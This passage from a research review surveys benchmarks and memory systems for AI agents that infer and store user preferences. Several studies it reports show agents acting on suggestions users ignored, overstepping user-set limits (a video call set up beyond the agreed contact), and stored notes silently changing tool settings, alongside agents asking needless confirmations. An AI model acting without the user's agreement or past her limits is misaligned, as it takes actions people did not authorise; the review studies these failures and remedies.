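The requirements also differ from preferences such as a liking for JetBlue. Two reviewers checked that each requirement reflected expectations users in general would share, and rejected any that seemed peculiar to the author. A model can therefore pass by knowing what almost anyone would want in that situation. But a booking agent could not work out from the phone's settings or from general knowledge whether this particular user prefers JetBlue to a nonstop flight.

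Shared problems and personal preferences can be hard to separate, because people's settings sometimes reflect their preferences. The user with the off-center balance may hear better in one ear. In that case, an agent that centered the balance for the podcast and left it there would solve the shared problem but undo a personal choice. The scoring for this task doesn't check whether the agent restores the old setting.

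### Preferences that surface with an option

A user may also learn what she wants from what the agent shows her. *ACCORD* (2026) includes such cases in 100 shopping tasks, with a catalogue of 1.2 million products, and 100 travel tasks adapted from UserBench. Its simulated users have four kinds of preference:

- A hard preference is a requirement that the user leaves out of her request but states if the agent asks.
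- A soft preference is one that she will give up for partial satisfaction.
- An unachievable preference is one that nothing in the catalogue meets, such as a color that is out of stock. She accepts an alternative once the agent explains the problem.
- A triggered preference is one that she expresses only after the agent mentions the relevant detail. Someone buying running shoes may not think about carbon-fiber plates until she hears that one pair has them.

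The table gives the range of average scores across five models, from Llama 3.1 70B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 means that the chosen option satisfied every preference of that kind:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Soft | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall but satisfied every preference in only 26 percent of the shopping tasks and 21 percent of the travel tasks. Prompting the models to decide before each step whether they were unsure of a preference, and to ask if they were, did not consistently help. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 96 to 23 percent.

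Much of the success on hard preferences came without asking the user anything, so the high scores don't necessarily reflect good questioning. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.71 on them in shopping, although it never messaged the user in at least half of the tasks it completed. Even if it met every hard preference in the other tasks, it must have met roughly 40 percent of them in the silent ones. It could have met those by luck, through sensible defaults, or from hints in the request. Soft preferences also score higher partly because an option that misses one still earns some credit.

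To learn a triggered preference, the assistant has to show the user the right thing, since a general question gets no answer. But the simulated user also partly causes the low scores. In the researchers' own checks, it expressed a triggered preference in only 78 percent of the shopping cases and 75 percent of the travel cases where it should have. The shopping figure is based on only about 35 such preferences.

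### Users without settled preferences

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) challenges the assumption behind most of this work that users already know what they want. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may have no opinion about tread depth because she has never heard of it. Asking her won't help, and her silence doesn't mean tread is unimportant to her.

A distinction borrowed from economics sorts features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them. She can judge *search features*, such as price, without help. She can judge *experience features* once she sees examples. Someone has to explain *credence features* to her, such as the difference between two fabrics. The same feature may fall into different groups for different people.

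To check this, they asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to state a preference on each of ten features. All 25 asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after reading an explanation. The study was small, most participants were probably under 30, and nobody bought anything. It shows that people often want help before they answer, but not that the preferences they then state would last or guide a real purchase.

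The CoShop benchmark has 300 simulated users, each based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. The target is an item that the person actually bought or liked. The user is at first aware of only a few of her preferences. She becomes aware of others when the agent asks about a feature, shows an example or explains, depending on the kind of feature. After at most five turns of conversation, the agent searches further and recommends five items. The user then picks one using only the preferences she is aware of by then.

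With every preference stated at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time. When it had to draw the preferences out in conversation, the user ended up with the right item 27.6 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 57.0 percent with users who could answer any question and 27.7 percent with users who needed examples or explanations for some features. Here are the results by catalogue, with the share of the user's preferences that she was aware of by the end in brackets:

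| Model | Clothing | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% (46%) | 21% (28%) | 6% (24%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% (54%) | 46% (40%) | 20% (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% (36%) | 35% (24%) | 11% (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% (31%) | 15% (19%) | 1% (18%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% (48%) | 23% (21%) | 8% (19%) |

GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, did best on films and books. It typically used all five turns to talk with the user, whereas GPT-5.2 often stopped after two or three and searched on its own. More searching couldn't make up for information the user had not yet given. None of the models explained technical features unprompted, so users never discovered their credence preferences.

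When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent. Giving agents the user's purchase or rating history did not help the two models tested. Agents in CoShop therefore succeed mostly by asking users questions and showing them items, and very little by inferring their preferences.

The low scores partly reflect how CoShop defines a preference. It counts every recorded property of the item the user chose as a preference, about 37 properties for clothes and 88 for a film or book. But someone who bought a sweater without a hood may not care about hoods at all. An agent also gets no credit for another sweater that she would have liked just as much.

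### How far inference models can adapt

The models described earlier can accommodate a user who is unaware of some attributes. Let $A$ be the set of attributes on which she has formed a preference so far. Her choices then depend on

$$R_{w,A}(x) = \sum_{k \in A} w_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

and the agent has to infer both her weights and what she has thought about:

$$P(w, A \mid u, C) \propto P_S(u \mid w, A, C)\,P(A \mid \text{what she has seen})\,P(w)$$

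This changes what her silence means. Suppose that half of all travelers would care about legroom if they thought of it. Those who care and think of it mention it 80 percent of the time, and nobody else mentions it. If everyone thinks of legroom, the chance that a traveler would care falls from 50 to 17 percent when her request leaves it out. If only 30 percent think of it, the chance falls to 43 percent. An agent could then show her two flights that differ in legroom. If she still didn't mention it, that would be much stronger evidence that she doesn't care.

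The same applies to choices, as with Freedman and colleagues' shopper who never noticed the cheaper packet. An agent that records what it has shown the user has a good starting point for estimating $A$.

This is enough for CoShop because its users' preferences are more stable than the word "constructed" suggests. The researchers fix each user's preferred value for every feature before the conversation starts. An example can make a user aware of a preference, but she never forgets or changes it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable.

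Suppose instead that a traveler's taste for legroom depends on whether the agent first showed her a spacious seat or a cramped one. No single set of weights would then explain both her choice and the one she would have made after seeing different flights. An agent could let the weights change over time and trust older evidence less, but it would need to know how each display affects her. Held-out accuracy would also lose its meaning, because the best flight on a new list would depend on what she had seen before. None of these benchmarks tests this, and CoShop ends after one purchase. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) extends the idea of a hidden profile to agents that can reuse an answer in later tasks.

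### What a simulated user's words contain

Two studies replaced simulated users with people on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another, tended to give all their information at the start, and made agents look more successful than they were with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o, which plays the user in UserBench, scored 71.2, and GPT-5.1, which plays the user in *ACCORD*, scored 73.5. For communication style alone, these two models scored 31.5 and 47.3, while people scored 87.4.

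Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. With Americans, the agent did better than simulations predicted on the hardest tasks and worse on moderately difficult ones. Some of that pattern may be chance, because they rated each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row is likely to do a little better on the next try. The agent completed 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulations were less accurate at predicting results for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

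These studies concern how often an agent completes a task, and the people in them were acting out written instructions. A more basic problem for inferring preferences is how a simulated user's words are chosen. Lin and colleagues' customers tended to mention what mattered most to them when they wrote about flights, and a listener could use that to infer their preferences. In UserBench, the agent's question or a random draw determines which preference the user mentions next. CoShop randomly picks which preferences a user knows at the start. In both benchmarks, a listener would therefore be wrong to treat an early mention as a sign of importance.

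In *ACCORD*, users' silence about hard requirements is also artificial, because the rules tell them to wait until they are asked. An agent trained on such users could learn that unmentioned attributes are often essential, which may not be true of real travelers.

The wording of the hints also has little connection with the options available. UserBench's simulator writes each hint from the preference, a prepared indirect statement and the conversation so far. It has no separate list of the flights on offer, so it can't choose the word "JetBlue" on the basis that it singles out the right flight. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the user always describes her preference rather than pointing to an option. An agent would gain nothing from interpreting her words in light of the other options, even if that would help with real customers.

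These benchmarks can show whether an agent asks useful questions, searches well and acts on what the user says. To test whether it can infer preferences from wording, researchers would need requests that people wrote while looking at the options, as in the flight game, or a simulator whose wording they had checked against such requests.

Evidence from choices is easier to simulate. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) gives each simulated user six preferences of differing importance and uses them to calculate whether the user would accept a complete plan. A language model then puts the decision into words without revealing the preferences. An agent can learn from these decisions because they depend on the user's preferences, even if the wording adds no information.

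## Tests of agents that carry preferences into later tasks

Most of the shopping benchmarks end with a purchase, so they don't test what an agent remembers for the next purchase. An agent with long-term memory usually saves short notes about its user, and a later session starts from those notes instead of the original conversation. The agent can make a mistake when it writes a note, looks for it later, or applies it to a new task.

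### From a booking to a note

Suppose the user asks for the JetBlue flight from the original list, where it is the only nonstop one. A full record would show that she chose a nonstop JetBlue flight for 400 dollars over one-stop flights for 250 and 200. If the agent shortens this to "chose JetBlue when it was the only direct flight", the note still preserves the main rival explanation, that she wanted a nonstop flight. If the agent shortens it again to "prefers JetBlue", the note loses that explanation and presents her loyalty to JetBlue as certain. In the earlier example with four possible users, her choice left the JetBlue loyalist and the nonstop flyer equally likely, at 35 percent each.

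The next week's options are a one-stop JetBlue flight for $300 and a nonstop Delta flight for $350. An agent with only the short note books JetBlue. If the user instead makes the choice herself and takes Delta, an agent that kept the first list can combine her two choices. This raises the probability that she is the nonstop flyer from 35 to 65 percent and lowers the probability that she is the loyalist to less than 1 percent. An agent that kept only notes has "prefers JetBlue" and "prefers Delta", and may conclude that she changed her mind.

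Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested three widely used memory frameworks and found that they often stored a preference as a general rule, without its personal context. The user may never notice, because, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a stored preference can silently set the default values an agent uses when it calls a tool, such as a flight search.

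### Which statements to store

*MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for buying movie tickets, with an unusually explicit rule for which preferences to record. After every message, a language model updates a list of the user's preferences. If the agent has narrowed the options to a few and asked the user to pick one, the model treats her pick as only a step in the booking and doesn't store it. If she freely says what she wants, the model stores it, even when her words match an item on the screen. When in doubt, it stores nothing.

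Under this rule, a user who names JetBlue unprompted when booking a flight would leave a record, but a user who answers "JetBlue" when the agent asks "JetBlue, Delta or American?" would not.

The theory supports part of this. The agent's question supplied the word "JetBlue", so her answer reveals little about how she would describe her own preferences. In Lin and colleagues' model, she is almost certainly just pointing to a flight. But her choice is still evidence. She turned down a 200-dollar fare, so she is very unlikely to be the bargain hunter, however the agent phrased its question. The rule discards this evidence. An agent could keep it by saving her choice and the list of options without calling the choice a preference.

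The rule can infer too much from free statements. MAESTRO marks each preference as hard, meaning the user will accept only matching options, or soft, meaning she would accept others. If she types the exact name of an item on the screen, MAESTRO marks the preference as hard, although the name may just be the easiest way to point to the item. If she repeats a soft preference without a word like "ideally", the model upgrades it to hard.

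These errors do limited harm in MAESTRO, because its memory lasts for only one booking. "Wants to watch Cosmic Laughs" describes tonight's plan fairly well, though it would be a poor guide to next month's. The model also has to keep any condition the user attaches to a preference at another step of the booking. This would preserve the condition in "JetBlue, if nobody else flies direct", but not one that appeared only in the list of flights.

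Lee and colleagues tested the whole MAESTRO system with 33 students, who each booked tickets with and without it, by text and by voice. Bookings made with MAESTRO left an average of 0.27 hard requirements unmet, compared with 0.61 by text and 0.42 by voice without it. More of the MAESTRO bookings were fully correct (76 percent, compared with 61 and 67 percent without it), but that difference was not statistically significant.

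The study can't show whether the storage rule works. MAESTRO also filtered and sorted the options on the screen and suggested which step to return to after a dead end, and either feature could explain the improvement. The researchers gave participants their preferences in writing and did not separately measure how accurately the model extracted them.

### Suggestions stored as preferences

A memory system also has to record who said what. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 scenarios for *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In each, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version, but in another she ignores the proposal and asks about something else. When the same kind of request comes up later, the assistant should go ahead if she agreed and otherwise ask first.

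In one case, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user replied by asking when her passport expired. LangMem, a memory framework, then stored a note that she preferred author-narrated audiobooks, citing a purchase she had never chosen. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested followed the supposed preference without checking.

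Chen and colleagues tested four memory systems with small, inexpensive models such as GPT-5.4-mini. The agents behaved correctly in both versions of a scenario at most 23 percent of the time. When given the full conversation instead of notes, they did so only 3 to 14 percent of the time. Larger models might do better.

They also examined the notes that two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, wrote about these conversations:

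| Agent and model | Accepted suggestions kept | Ignored suggestions kept | Kept ignored suggestions recorded as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 62% | 22% | 86% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 41% | 98% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 28% | 29% | 100% |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that between 19 and 63 percent of all ignored suggestions became confirmed information about the user. OpenJarvis kept ignored suggestions as often as accepted ones.

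This is a worse error than turning "chose JetBlue" into "prefers JetBlue", because she hadn't chosen anything. Every model of inference from behavior starts with something the person did, but here the memory recorded the assistant's words as hers.

Waiting for an explicit yes would not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues looked at 395 assistant proposals in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted only 7 percent of them and went along with another 41 percent. They neither acknowledged nor built on 24 percent, and they revised or rejected most of the rest. Someone who goes along with a proposal once may not want it as a standing rule.

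Memory systems differ in how they treat such replies. In a follow-up with 40 scenarios, LangMem recorded a general preference for 79 percent of the proposals it retained after the user tacitly accepted them. For proposals it retained after the user ignored them, the figure was 77 percent. The corresponding figures for another system, MemOS, were 5 and 2 percent. But when the user explicitly agreed, MemOS also recorded a general preference in only 57 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for LangMem.

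### Inferring a preference across tasks

An agent can also look for a pattern across many requests. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MPT, which has 4,695 test cases based on 459 histories averaging about 15 sessions each. In one example, a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car. She then asks for a flight without saying which class, and the agent should choose economy.

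The cases differ in how much direct evidence the history contains. In *recall*, the missing detail appears several times. In *induction*, it appears once, so the agent also needs evidence from other kinds of request. In *transfer*, it never appears, as with the flight class. The table gives average scores across five models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, for requests with no other clues. A score of 100 means the agent filled in every missing detail correctly and added no wrong ones.

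| What the model receives | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41 | 37 | 16 |
| Notes from LangMem | 45 | 43 | 17 |
| Notes from A-MEM | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| Notes from PREFINE | 78 | 72 | 32 |

PREFINE is Yoon and colleagues' own method. After each session, a language model proposes a description of the user's preference, and a checking step compares it with everything the user has done so far. If the description goes beyond the evidence or is too specific, the checking step sends it back for revision. PREFINE was the only method that did better on transfer than using the full history, but its score of 32 is still low. The score fell to 17 when the history also contained requests that conflicted with the preference.

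MPT tests whether models can carry a preference into later tasks. In Qiu and colleagues' hotel and shopping tasks, models instead carried over a skill for learning preferences and applied it to simulated users whose preferences were new.

Yoon and colleagues infer that preference from what the user requested, without considering the options she turned down. A user who rented a compact car because it was the last one on the lot would count as frugal. The researchers also assume that every preference persists and that most of the relevant requests support it. The correct answer is therefore always to carry the preference over, so an agent can't lose points for generalizing when it shouldn't.

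Real people may not be this consistent. Nineteen annotators largely agreed about which settings express a preference for low cost, but that doesn't show that people who choose cheap restaurants also choose cheap flights. Someone may save on restaurants to pay for a better plane seat. The histories can't show whether real people are consistent either, because the researchers assembled many of the users from separate conversations.

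### True preferences that don't apply

An accurately recorded preference may not apply to a particular task. A user who prefers JetBlue may be booking for her mother, or for a client who is paying. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and request, but the circumstances differ, so the preference should guide the answer in only one.

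For example, one user at a market wants advice on what to order. According to the stored note, she drinks only pour-over coffee made with single-origin beans. She can afford it in one situation, but in the other her wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. The model chooses among four prepared replies in one test and writes its own in the other.

| Model | Right choice in both situations | Appropriate written answer in both | Preference used in both written answers |
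|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 11% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54% | 13% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

Most of these recent models could recognize a suitable reply far more often than they could write one. When a user had too little credit for the coffee she likes, Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply that recommended the house drip. But when it wrote its own reply, it told her to skip the coffee in the urn and visit another shop later. The prepared replies may have helped by showing the model that it could set her preference aside.

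The scoring is stricter than a real user might be. Someone who drinks only one kind of coffee might well prefer to wait, but PairPref counts advice to wait as a failure. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which an answer offered one option based on the preference and one that wasn't, although an unsure agent can sensibly reply that way. Treating such cases differently would probably raise the scores but is unlikely to remove the whole gap.

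Filtering notes by topic wouldn't help here. A classifier given only the preference and the request labeled the preference usable in both situations for 99.4 percent of pairs. Likewise, a note about JetBlue is on topic for every flight search, including the one for her mother.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem. A user asked for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent found suitable ones but still connected them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms.

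### Preferences that leak into unrelated work

Dabas and colleagues gave agents notes with harmless facts about a user's private life, then asked for a professional task that required a tool. The notes should have had no effect on the task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The agent may then choose the "quick" setting for checking the data instead of the "comprehensive" one. They call this effect *memory-induced tool drift*.

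The benchmark has 105 scenarios covering five user traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven fields, such as healthcare and finance. Each scenario lists the important settings and the values that would be worse for the task. The eight models changed 5 to 12 percent of these settings for the worse when the notes about the user were neutral, and 38 to 83 percent when the notes showed one of the five traits.

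Those figures describe a worst case, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Many of the notes also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped in notes written for other scenarios, the excess over neutral notes fell from 43 to 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4, but only from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shared words therefore explain part of the effect, and more of it for GPT-5.4 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

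The researchers also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The personal notes shifted it in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be, for instance, impatient in every task. When the researchers reversed this shift, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of the 66 cases where the notes had changed its choice. The model seems to have treated a habit from private life as an instruction for work.

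To see whether real tools are at risk, Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed ones and flagged 10 percent as having settings that such notes might alter. They then wrote scenarios for 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. This shows that ordinary tools have vulnerable settings, but not how often users' real notes change them.

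### Evidence from deployed assistants

There is little public evidence about deployed assistants. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) collected 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories that users had obtained under European data protection law and donated for research. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had made 95.36 percent of 7,051 memory updates on its own, while users had asked for the rest. The study contrasts this with the statement "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" on OpenAI's help page from around February 2026.

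An automatic update may record something the user said about herself rather than an inference. These counts also don't measure how many entries generalize from a single choice, or how often an entry later leads to a wrong action. Donated histories could help measure the first, because they include the messages that triggered each entry. Researchers could check whether a note such as "prefers JetBlue" came from a stated preference or from one booking.

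### Carrying over too much or too little

Users have to repeat their preferences when an agent remembers too little. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), an assistant without memory matched users' preferences about how it should interact with them 49.6 percent of the time, barely better than the 45.2 percent expected by chance. An assistant can also fail to use preferences that have been stored. In two cases the researchers examined closely, three memory systems had each saved the relevant preference, but none retrieved it before the assistant acted.

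Reducing one kind of error can increase another. When Chen and colleagues switched on memory in Hermes with the Qwen model, needless requests for confirmation fell by 24 percentage points, but the agent acted on ignored suggestions 14 points more often. With the DeepSeek model, Hermes still asked for needless confirmation 68 percent of the time.

These errors are rarely equally serious. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds, while a wrong booking may be impossible to refund. For next week's choice between the one-stop JetBlue flight and the nonstop Delta flight, an agent that kept the probabilities of all four possible users would rate JetBlue only about 0.2 units better on average, where one unit is worth 100 dollars to a user who dislikes paying. A question that revealed which kind of user she was would be worth about 1.7 units. An agent that had saved only "prefers JetBlue" would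 rate JetBlue 5.5 units better and would have no reason to ask.

### Remedies

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of agents that check for the user's agreement before acting. Their system records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Before any action with outside effects, the agent checks this record and the original conversation. If the user has not agreed to the action, the agent asks her first. Across ten combinations of models and memory, agents without the system acted on ignored suggestions, or outside the agreed limits, in 22 to 57 percent of the relevant cases. With the system, they did so in 8 to 13 percent.

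The agents also became better at handling both versions of a scenario, which requires them to go ahead when the user has agreed, so they didn't achieve this just by asking about everything. They still got both versions right only 36 to 56 percent of the time. Much of the improvement may come from the checks rather than the ledger. In a comparison using MemOS, adding the ledger to the same checks helped significantly with DeepSeek but not with Qwen. All the actions were simulated, so the tests don't measure how many confirmations real users would tolerate.

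**Limiting scope.** A note can include the situations it applies to, but the agent has to keep those limits and follow them. OpenJarvis kept the user's stated limits in only 4 to 11 percent of the restricted arrangements it remembered, compared with 59 to 73 percent for Hermes. Models can also break limits they can see. One user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models given the full conversation also set up a video call with her editor.

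Telling models to ignore irrelevant notes helps somewhat. In Dabas and colleagues' scenarios, one such prompt reduced how often GPT-5.4 chose worse settings from 50 to 33 percent, still far above the 7 percent with neutral notes. In PairPref, a stricter prompt raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's pairs of written answers that were appropriate from 18 to 27 percent. But with that prompt, seven of the eight models also became less likely to use the preference where it applied when they chose among prepared replies.

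A separate relevance filter removed every harmful note from Dabas and colleagues' scenarios, where private life and work had nothing in common. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10 percent of the irrelevant notes and kept only 61 percent of the relevant ones. One relevant note was that the user followed Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it implies that she is vegetarian.

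*HabitusMem* (2026) also records whether a preference still holds. If a user withdraws a preference, the system marks the note as withdrawn instead of deleting it, so the agent can still recognize the old preference when it turns up in different words.

PREFINE's checking step comes closest to testing whether an agent should keep its uncertainty about a preference. In a comparison on three of the models, repeated rewriting without the check lowered the score on requests with no other clues from 22 to 13, while rewriting with the check raised it to 58. An agent therefore benefits from comparing a proposed preference with the record before saving it. But PREFINE saves a single description, without probabilities or rival explanations, so it could still save "prefers JetBlue" if that fitted every booking so far. Yoon and colleagues recommend letting users see and correct the description, which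 would help if they noticed an error.

Storing the options along with the user's choice is the most direct way to prevent the JetBlue error, but no published study appears to have tested it. Researchers could adapt MPT to do so by attaching the rejected options to each past request and including some requests where the user had no real alternative. They could then compare agents that remember the options with agents that remember only the choice.

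Storing the options would probably not be enough. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full conversation, the agents had the evidence they needed in 71 percent of the errors they made. An agent that saved the list of flights would also have to consult it before the next booking and work out which preference would explain the user's choice of JetBlue.
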